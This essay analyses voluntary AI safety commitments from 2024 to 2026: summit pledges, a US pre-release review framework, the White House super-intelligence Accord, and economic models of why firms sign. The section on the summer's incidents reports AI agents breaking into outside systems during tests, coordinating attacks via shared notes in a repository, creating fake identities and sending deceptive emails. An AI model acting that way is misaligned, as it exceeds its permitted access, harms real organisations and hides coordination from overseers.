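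The leaders who had convened the Seoul summit were in no position to press signatories to meet the deadline. Sunak had lost a general election six weeks after the summit, and South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024. Before winning that election, Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI developers, but by January 2025 it had put no bill before Parliament. A signatory that missed the deadline therefore risked little more than bad publicity.

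The British institute tried to fill the gap by holding a conference in San Francisco in November 2024, where signatories could discuss their frameworks. A former host can hold such a conference on its own initiative, but it cannot decide what ministers discuss at another country's summit.

### New Delhi: a different kind of promise

A year later India had its own aims for the series. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* quotes him describing them as part of "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that he based India's AI strategy on democratisation, scale and sovereignty.

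Under the first of the two commitments, companies will study how people actually use AI, to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The evidence should inform policy on jobs, among other areas. The second commitment concerns testing AI systems in more languages and in the settings where people use them, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

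Vaishnaw named the Indian signatories but referred to the others only as leading frontier companies. Outlook Business printed the Indian names as Sarvam, "Bharatjan", "Yani" and Soket. The middle two are probably BharatGen and Gnani.ai, developers of Indian-language models and voice systems. Just appearing beside the world's largest developers has some value for small companies like these.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the two New Delhi commitments "safety commitments", which overstates their connection to safety. Testing in more languages does bear on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Swahili. But neither commitment covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities, government access before release or the circumstances in which a company would stop. The first also required little change from at least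 one large developer, since Anthropic had been publishing statistics on how people use its models since early 2025.

Whether this amounts to decline depends on what the summits are for. TIME recalled that their designers had wanted a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, and by that standard the New Delhi summit was far from the original purpose. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh more sympathetically describes a conversation that began with existential risk and broadened at each summit until it covered the effects of AI on people's lives. Her reading has considerable merit. A country with no frontier developer may reasonably worry more about lost jobs, and about systems that work badly in its languages, than about a catastrophe that its officials cannot prevent. India might well have taken less interest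 in a series that stayed in Britain and kept to Britain's agenda.

### What a rotating host changes

A fixed summit date helps at the start of a negotiation. The Seoul summit came less than seven months after Bletchley, and the hosts needed something to announce on the first day, so the parties had to finish a text. Rotating the host country also adds signatories, because each host has a strong incentive to bring in its own companies. Samsung and Naver signed in Seoul, and Sarvam and Soket signed in New Delhi.

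The host of the next summit gets little credit for checking promises that another government announced, and much more for announcing its own. Checking would also risk embarrassing companies that the host wants to attend and perhaps invest. If companies expect the next host to have other interests, they risk less by signing a demanding text than they would if the same officials were going to call them back in a year. Their signatures may therefore be weaker evidence of what they intend to do.

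The two main promises of the series were the Seoul commitments and access to models. The Seoul commitments had a full text, named signatories and a deadline, but the summit at which they fell due only took note of them. The promise of access had almost no text, but a permanent institute with its own budget and staff kept asking for models. The British experience suggests that a convener who has to choose should set up a permanent office to follow up rather than spend another month drafting, though one institute in one country is limited evidence.

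At Bletchley, governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. When the Seoul summit closed, participants expected the next edition in time for Paris, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Bengio remained chair as the summit hosts changed. The summits could have arranged a similar report on whether companies were keeping their Seoul promises, but nobody received such a mandate.

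## How were the two American texts of 2026 drafted, and by whom?

Officials drafted the framework for government review of new models, and three of the largest developers edited it together. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with some help from Huang and officials. The administration published the Accord on the day of the signing but kept the framework private.

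### The order behind the review framework

The framework carries out an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Mondaq traces the order to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help. The order was a marked change for Trump, who had revoked Biden's order and resisted proposals that might slow AI development.

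In May, before the order was ready, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and others on the White House's plans (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*). People familiar with the plan thought Trump might sign the order that Thursday, but the White House put it on hold at the urging of Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks. Semafor attributed their success to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, who wanted AI to advance quickly.

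How much the three men gained depends on what the May version required. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology blog, described a mandatory 90-day review that would have worked as an approval gate, but Semafor reported that the order would not have created a licensing regime. Both could be right if companies had to submit their models but did not need approval to release them. In that case, the change from mandatory to voluntary review mattered far more than the shorter deadline, though the blog is a weak source for the claim that review was mandatory.

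The June order made participation voluntary, with a review of up to 30 days. Nolan reported that it let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify. Officials had until 1 August to work out the rest.

### Three companies edit the government's draft

The cyber director's office sent its draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. They must have returned them between 2 June and 3 August, since a White House official confirmed that the text was final by the later date (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

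One of their requests has become public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, says they asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. The White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Developers often test small variations of a model this way, and if each counted as a new release, they might have to wait 30 days before trying it. The request was therefore reasonable, but granting it may let some members of the public use a model version the government has not reviewed. How often that happens will depend on the framework's definition of an A/B test, which outsiders cannot check.

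The companies probably strengthened their request by making it together. If OpenAI had asked alone, officials could have found out whether Anthropic and Google could manage without the exemption, and perhaps refused the request.

Officials had a practical reason to consult these three companies, which all knew from experience what a review involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had worked with Anthropic on its two export-controlled models in June and with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to a model. But these were also the companies that the framework would affect first. Reflection AI, which the office had briefed in May, is not among the reported editors.

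The administration answered complaints about this narrow consultation by saying it was engaging with "many more" industry partners, according to The Next Web. That may well be true, but those partners seem to have joined later. On Tuesday 4 August the White House met company staff to review what Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, called the "completed version". Fortune (2026) instead called it the current draft, which would have left the newcomers some chance to change it. The evidence favours a finished text, since CBS News had an official's confirmation and Schwartz and Palazzolo had five sources. If so, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the smaller companies at the meeting had little choice but to take part or stay out.

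Even the companies' agreement is somewhat uncertain. Nolan reported that those present had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology noted a week later that no participant had publicly described a final agreement. The White House was still working on testing standards and the roles of several agencies, so the companies may have agreed to hand over models before knowing exactly how officials would test them.

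### What the companies reportedly agreed to

The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. This vagueness gives the NSA's director wide discretion and makes it hard for a developer to predict whether its next model will qualify. The White House commitments of 2023 defined their scope more clearly by naming the existing models that a new one had to surpass.

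Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than checkpoints saved partway through training. Tests of a nearly finished model are more accurate because a model's abilities may change during training. But a company that has already planned its launch will find it expensive to fix a serious flaw in the last month, and under a voluntary scheme officials can only ask it to wait. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, which may make it harder for a company to know whose objections count.

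During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Nolan cited an Axios report that the developer's own employees would have limited access too. If so, this may be the framework's most demanding term, because developers use unreleased models in their own work, sometimes for months, and would have to give up much of that use while officials tested the model. Earlier proposals for regulating AI had often overlooked the risks of such internal use. It is unclear how this restriction fits with the freedom to continue A/B tests.

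The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, and companies that develop such models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit one anyway. The exclusion covers models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose releases worry US officials most. It may make little difference to these companies, which have no obvious reason to volunteer for an American security review.

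### Why the administration kept the framework private

An official said that the administration would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified, The Next Web reported. Fortune could not establish whether the reason for this policy was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside researchers or something else.

National security could justify some of the secrecy. A published benchmark might show foreign governments which hacking abilities American officials look for, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But an adversary would probably learn much less from the length of the review or the definition of a covered model, and journalists had reported the outline of both within days.

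Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, will know the details. A small developer that hopes to reach the frontier next year cannot prepare for a review without knowing its terms.

Members of Congress had no more access to the rules than other outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", and her bill would move oversight of frontier models to one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted less oversight and feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Neither could tell from the text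 whether their fears were justified.

Pressure to publish grew over the following month. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had asked for the document's release. The administration had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

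### The summer's incidents and a rejected watchdog

By then the companies had a more urgent problem than the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety or security tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nolan reported that two OpenAI researchers traced that breach to early May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. (Agents are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision.) The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work.

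A contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access during a test, and the model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. In its own July tests, Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards, so its count is weak evidence of how often the public versions would behave this way. The tests do show that the models could readily move from a simulated target to a real one.

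AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the large developers, adds that OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system. AP reported that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

AP described the White House meeting of 29 September as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and noted that plans for new data centres had provoked local opposition among supporters of both parties. Trump said that the executives had also agreed to address this opposition by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. The Accord's four steps do not include those promises.

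Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wanted a stronger response to the safety problem and backed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a nonprofit that oversees American securities brokers. Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk told Trump that they opposed it, and the plan collapsed, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *젠슨황·저커버그 vs 아모데이…백악관서 AI 위험 설전*. They said they worried that such a body would give too much influence to companies that already dominated the market, according to Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026). This objection has some force, since the proposal's three backers were also the three companies that had edited the review framework. But its proponents ran very large companies themselves and had their own interest in avoiding a watchdog.

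Disagreement among the developers became public in September, when Amodei called for AI development to slow down. Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), although Musk had opposed the body that might have supervised a slowdown. Zuckerberg thought that each company should set its own pace, and Huang argued that the industry could be both fast and safe.

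### From a state dinner to a draft

Zuckerberg raised the idea of an accord at a state dinner for China's president on 24 September, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese summary of American reporting. He was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the big AI companies could accept before their next meeting with Trump.

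24h reported that all three men stayed in touch while they completed the text. If that is correct, Johnson's involvement is as important as Zuckerberg's. As Speaker, he had great influence over which bills the House voted on, so he could advance or delay an AI law while helping to prepare a voluntary alternative to one.

Zuckerberg sent his draft to other executives before the lunch. Huang asked for support from Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Amodei and Musk. Both men had ties to the administration. In March a White House official had said that they were expected to join the president's council of science and technology advisers, with Sacks as a co-chair, according to Barchart. Zuckerberg was also speaking frequently to Trump and to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose responsibilities include a government unit that tests AI models,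 according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026).

The evidence that Zuckerberg was the drafter is fairly good, though it all comes from anonymous sources. Semafor had one source for its first report and two others who confirmed it, and Politico then found five people who supported the account, according to Stan. Two of those five said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch, but they did not identify any words the officials had changed. The officials may have changed the title, since "super intelligence" was Trump's preferred term. But Huang was leading a push for the same term, so it could have come from him.

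On 27 September, while the Accord was being drafted, Trump dined with Amodei at the White House, their first meeting in person. Amodei had criticised the White House for playing down the dangers of AI, and without his signature the Accord would have lacked the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown. The dinner may have helped persuade him to sign, although there is no direct evidence that the two men discussed the draft.

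### The lunch and the argument that followed

Trump and Johnson hosted about two dozen chief executives in the East Room on 29 September, where Zuckerberg presented the proposed text. According to 凤凰网, when Amodei raised concerns about safety, Zuckerberg replied that the best way to deal with them was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. His reply gave anyone who shared Amodei's concerns a reason to sign the text.

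A smaller group of executives then went to the Roosevelt Room to settle the principles with White House aides and advisers. There, Huang and others asked Amodei why he spoke about AI's abilities and risks in such extreme terms. He answered that it was important to be honest with the public. Every published version of this exchange appears to come from one Journal story, which relied on unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, noted that her publication had not verified the account.

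Stan puts the exchange just after the executives had agreed to sign, while 凤凰网 puts it during the session that settled the text. Most likely, they agreed in principle over lunch and worked out the details afterwards. Either way, Huang and the others were challenging Amodei's public statements, and no account mentions a dispute over the wording of the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. If he is right about the optimism, Amodei's warnings were a problem for the other signatories even though the text did not mention those warnings.

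The executives mostly kept the disagreement to themselves in front of reporters. Amodei said companies and government could win safely if they worked together, and Trump praised him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the lunch one of the most constructive and cooperative industry meetings he had seen, according to SBS.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Trump signed the Accord with Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have explained why.

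Microsoft's absence is more puzzling than Amazon's, because Huang had reportedly asked Nadella for his support. Both companies build their own models, but they may have argued that the text, which applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, did not cover them because they mainly sell other developers' models to their cloud customers. Nvidia, however, signed even though its main business is chips. Microsoft and Amazon may also have lacked time, since a large company's lawyers might reasonably want more than a few days to consider what an "independent external auditor" would be entitled to see.

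Zuckerberg described the Accord to reporters as one that "the whole industry could come to". Two of the largest American technology companies are absent, which weakens that description, although absent companies could still join. Smaller developers are also missing, and the Accord matters to them mainly if Congress later turns it into law.

### The four layers and the December dates

The Accord is a single page of about 300 words. The conservative Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits", and on 3 December officials met the six signatories to set dates for those layers. The table combines the Accord's text with the White House's December statement, as CNA and Sputnik quoted it. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends.

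| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
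| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The promise about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. The audit and the board committee go beyond the 2023 commitments, which called for some outside testing but did not ask anyone to check a company's controls as a whole. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, a legal commentary, calls the audit the most interesting feature because managers are no longer the only people who judge whether their own controls work. It also defends the lack of technical detail, arguing that detailed rules could soon become obsolete.

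The Accord calls for less public reporting than the 2023 commitments did. The seven companies of 2023 promised to publish reports on their new models. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, and nothing obliges the company to tell anyone else what the auditor found. A company could correct half of the problems found in an audit and not tell officials or the public about the rest.

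The December dates made the promises more definite, but most of the promises are to hire people, form teams and make plans. Oddly, companies must hire auditors by the end of December, a month before they need even minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Starting early could be useful if the auditors help improve the standards, but they could then end up checking compliance with rules they helped write. The board review has the weakest wording because companies only have to aim for 31 January, so one that misses the date has arguably still kept its word.

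The minimum standards are internal as well, which suggests that each company will write its own. In September the signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but the December statement gives no date for a common standard. As of 4 December 2026, none of the deadlines had arrived.

### How supporters and critics read the Accord

Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled. According to Basu, he wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who had just signed the Accord, called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". His remarks suggest that he didn't think the four layers were enough.

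The Accord's sentence on future laws is cautious ("over time, it may make sense"), so Amodei could present it as an opening for the regulation he wanted, while Sacks could point out that it promised nothing. Huang, who had said in September that he wanted no new AI laws, could sign it for the same reason. The sentence could have been a concession to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could equally have been in Zuckerberg's first draft, since opponents of new laws gave up very little by accepting it.

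Outside experts were mostly sceptical. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told AP that the Accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the government should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center called for strong legal liability and regulation, and for changes to the competition that pushes developers to take risks. The Accord does little about that competition, because each signatory can see that its rivals have made the same promises, but not whether they are spending as much time and money on keeping them.

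AP also noted that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers, and that they signed to write future rules in advance. If Congress copied the Accord into law, the six companies would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to build the same teams and committees from scratch.

The argument is plausible for a mid-sized developer approaching the frontier. It is less plausible for independent researchers, whom the blog also mentions, because the text covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models. The blog also overstates how much the companies changed their positions when it says that "these same companies" had spent September demanding binding oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI had called for stricter rules, but Huang and Zuckerberg had argued against them, and the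 Accord was much closer to what those two had wanted all along.

Politicians disagreed about what should come next. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety. His comment is probably better evidence of support for a future law than the sentence in the Accord, because he could help pass one. But by saying "eventually", he committed himself to very little.

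### What differed with the drafter

The officials who drafted the review framework asked companies to hand over an unreleased model to the government for up to a month. Under Zuckerberg's text, each company chooses its auditor, writes its standards and reports to its own board, and officials need not see a model at all. His terms are probably easier because his own company would have to meet them.

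There are other explanations, however. The officials were carrying out an order that already required them to arrange government access, while Zuckerberg had five days to find principles that rivals could accept. Any text written that quickly would probably have been short and general. The officials' framework was also voluntary, and at least one of its terms changed because companies asked. If the original drafts were public, readers could see how much each side changed them and weigh these explanations more easily.

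The government still contributed much to a text it did not write. Trump provided the occasion, signed the page and published it under the White House's name. If Zuckerberg had only emailed his draft to the other companies, it would have been an industry code, and Amodei could have turned it down without refusing the president. In December, officials also called the signatories back and obtained dates that the original lacked. A government that lets a company write the first version can therefore still tighten it later, if the company wants to stay on good terms.

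Executives' influence also depended on which officials they dealt with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked through the cyber director's office and edited the framework, but they could not save their proposed watchdog. Zuckerberg is not among the framework's reported editors. He helped stop the first version of the order in May and argued against the watchdog in a call with Trump in August. A month later, he took his own draft to the Speaker and the president.

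## Why do developers sign commitments they could refuse?

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord in September 2026, and neither has suffered any reported penalty. The six signatories could have refused too. Economists who study pollution agreements mostly explain that companies sign voluntary agreements because they fear a law. This only partly explains the AI commitments, because that threat has often been weak and governments have offered companies other reasons to sign.

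### How a possible law sets the price

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) provides the standard model. A firm can accept a voluntary commitment that costs it V, or refuse and face a probability p that the legislature will impose a mandate that costs it M. The firm does best to accept whenever V is no more than p × M. If the mandate would cost 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, refusing costs the firm 40 on average, so it would accept a commitment that costs 35 and turn down one that costs 45.

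The agreement can therefore be much weaker than the law it displaces. Unless the law is certain to pass, its expected cost (p × M) is less than its full cost (M), and a firm that reasons this way won't volunteer to bear the full cost. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that a law that is more likely to pass generally leads to a stronger agreement.

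Where the deal falls between 0 and 40 depends on bargaining power. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) describes a range of possible deals, from the most the firm will accept down to the least the government will accept instead of trying to legislate. In the paper's model, each further measure costs more than the last.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed law contains ten safety measures, which cost the firm 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a total of 100. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, its expected cost to the firm is 40, so the firm will agree to six measures, which cost 36, but not to seven, which cost 49. A government that tries for the law can expect four measures, so it gains from a certain deal on five or six. It gets six if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the firm can make the offer instead, the government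 gets four, or perhaps three if it also wants to avoid the effort of passing a bill. Fleckinger and Glachant assume a regulator who cares only about the public's welfare, but a government that has already announced a ceremony may settle for less.

A firm can also improve its position by adopting some measures before the talks begin. In the same model, this leaves the government less to gain from a law, so the government makes less effort to pass one. Suppose the firm adopts three of the ten measures, at a cost of 9, and the chance of a law falls to 20%. If the talks fail, it now expects to pay 27.2 (20% of 100 plus 80% of 9), so it will agree to five measures in total instead of six. AI developers' safety frameworks may have had this effect. But when Donelan defended Britain's reliance on voluntary measures in 2023, she argued that a law would take too long. The effect also disappears in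 a variant of the model where officials can influence only how strict the law is.

Companies can also lobby to lower the probability of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats that probability as the outcome of a contest between green and polluting lobby groups. If lobbying cuts the chance of a law from 40% to 20%, it also halves the most that a firm will accept in a voluntary deal. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks may have achieved something similar in May 2026, when they persuaded the White House to put its executive order on hold.

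The argument that companies sign to avoid regulation assumes that signing removes the threat of it. Fleckinger and Glachant write that in a traditional voluntary agreement, the regulator promises to make no further policy. But in 2023 the Biden administration announced an executive order and a push for legislation on the day of the ceremony. If a mandate would cost a firm 100 and signing only lowers its chance from 40% to 30%, signing is worth 10 to the firm, rather than the 40 it would be worth if it removed the threat entirely. Avoiding rules is therefore a poor explanation for the 2023 signatures. More likely, the commitments cost the companies little, or the companies hoped to influence the rules that were coming anyway.

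### Why a company might want its rivals to sign instead

When there are several firms, each may prefer to let the others bear the cost. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. If both firms sign, each cuts its emissions to 8. If only one signs, it has to cut to 6 while the other continues to emit 10.

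| | Firm B signs | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A signs** | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A earns 100, B earns 84 | Each earns 64 after tax |

If A expects B to sign, A does better by staying out, since it earns 100 instead of 96. If A expects B to stay out, A does better by signing, since it earns 84 instead of 64. The stable outcome is therefore that one firm signs and the other free-rides, benefiting from the lifted threat without paying for it. The target is still met. With a stricter target of 12 units, however, the lone signatory would earn only 36, the same as under the tax, so possibly neither firm would sign.

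AI safety fits this example imperfectly. A factory can make up for a rival's pollution by cutting its own, but Anthropic can't make up for a dangerous OpenAI model by testing Claude more. Developers can still free-ride on the political benefit. If six companies persuade Congress to wait by signing, Microsoft and Amazon also benefit from the delay, without having promised to hire an auditor. Neither has said that this was its reason for not making that promise.

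A government can make refusing less attractive by naming the companies that did not sign, or by publishing a list of signatories and letting journalists identify who is missing. Hindustan Times named two executives of the software company Palantir, Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, among those who attended the September lunch without signing, although Palantir had joined the 2023 commitments. Such publicity probably matters most to companies whose customers care about safety pledges. Despite the publicity, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had not joined the Accord by early December.

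A stronger remedy is to make the deal lapse unless every company signs. In the example, A would then compare 96 with 64 and sign. But this gives the most reluctant company a veto. More ambitious deals also need more signatures. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) models an industry of ten identical firms. At least four must join to cut the industry's pollution by 40%, even if those four stop polluting completely, and all ten must join to eliminate it. By the same logic, a promise never to release a certain kind of dangerous model needs every developer able to build one to sign, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the Accord set a minimum number of signatories.

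Even if every company joined, one could still sign and then do little, which Brau and Carraro (2011) discuss as "symbolic cooperation" in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*. McEvoy and Stranlund consider agreements whose members pay for an independent enforcer who can inspect and punish them. The expense prevents some agreements from forming, but those that do form attract more members than they would if enforcement were free. The watchdog that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google proposed in the summer of 2026 could have become such an enforcer. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor and nobody imposes a penalty, which may be a serious weakness. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) found that voluntary commitments led to good outcomes in every scenario of a short AI race, but its model included sanctions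 on companies that broke their pledges.

### What a government can offer

Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* says that firms join such agreements partly because they fear regulation, but also to develop new skills ahead of their competitors and to show customers that they behave responsibly. AI negotiations offer similar rewards, though the evidence that these rewards change companies' decisions varies a good deal.

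Governments can easily offer developers public recognition. Basu reported that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" at the September signing. In June his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had thanked companies that cooperated with the executive order on model testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Praise from officials doesn't prove that companies signed to get it. There is better evidence in the Seoul commitments, which four companies joined too late to change the text, some of them days before the Paris summit. Being listed as signatories was presumably worth something to them.

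Officials can also reassure the public about the companies' technology. At the December meeting on the Accord, officials and signatories repeated the government's view that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies surely welcomed this, but the statement does not present it as a reward for signing.

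Some developers have asked for lighter or later regulation in return for cooperating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies' policy submissions to the US government as "pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation". Its examples from Anthropic concern energy supply and barriers to deployment, which have little to do with safety law. The evidence that a government has agreed to such an exchange is weaker. The Accord does not promise to delay or block any law. Signing the EU's code of practice has a clearer legal benefit because it helps a company meet its duties under the AI Act, but it does not prevent new laws.

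The best-documented case of developers influencing later rules is the review framework of August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obtained the exemption for A/B tests while helping to edit the framework, before there was a final text to accept, so the case is stronger evidence for the value of taking part early than for the value of signing. Signatories of the Accord may get another opportunity to influence rules. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported, though the Free Press Journal noted that it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force.

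A company that falls out with the government can lose its federal business. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic sought guarantees that the US military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later paused the designation, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Other developers could see that a dispute with this administration might be expensive. But Anthropic's dispute was over how the military could use its models, not a safety pledge to the public. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all sell to the federal government and did not sign the Accord,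 so contracts probably did not depend on signing it.

A shared text can also assure each company that its rivals will bear the same safety costs. Competitors can undercut a company that spends on safety, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. In the model, a legal minimum sometimes leaves both companies better off and the technology safer, and they would be willing to pay for such a rule. But a minimum set too low can lead the builder to invest less in safety than it would with no rule.

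The model's minimums are binding, but a voluntary text gives much less assurance. Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 fits this motive well, because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The Accord gives him only a little of what he wanted, because he can't see how much Meta or xAI spends on its controls.

### Who gains most from the same text

The same commitment can cost one company a much larger share of its revenue than another. Suppose an outside audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns $50 million. The large developer may welcome the requirement despite its own cost, because the start-up might have to raise its prices or leave the market. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A voluntary commitment can't raise the start-up's costs directly, since the start-up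 can decline to sign. It can do so only if customers begin to demand the audit or legislators later require it, which is why smaller developers care so much about whether these commitments become law.

A company that already does most of what the text asks has even more reason to sign. Suppose a voluntary deal costs 30, and the mandate from the earlier example costs 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. A company starting from nothing spends 30 to avoid an expected cost of 40, so it gains 10 by signing. A company that has already spent 25 on the same measures spends only 5 more to avoid an expected cost of 30 (40% of the remaining 75), so it gains 25. It also gets the same public praise as the company that had to make all the changes.

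This helps to explain why developers whose practices already resembled the 2023 commitments signed so readily. It also means that a signature from the most careful company may change very little, while the most useful signature comes from a company that would have to change its behaviour. A convener who wants a long list quickly will find the careful companies much easier to recruit. The convener can make their signatures change more by asking for something that even they don't yet do, but each such addition makes the other companies harder to recruit.

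### Why six companies signed when the president opposed regulation

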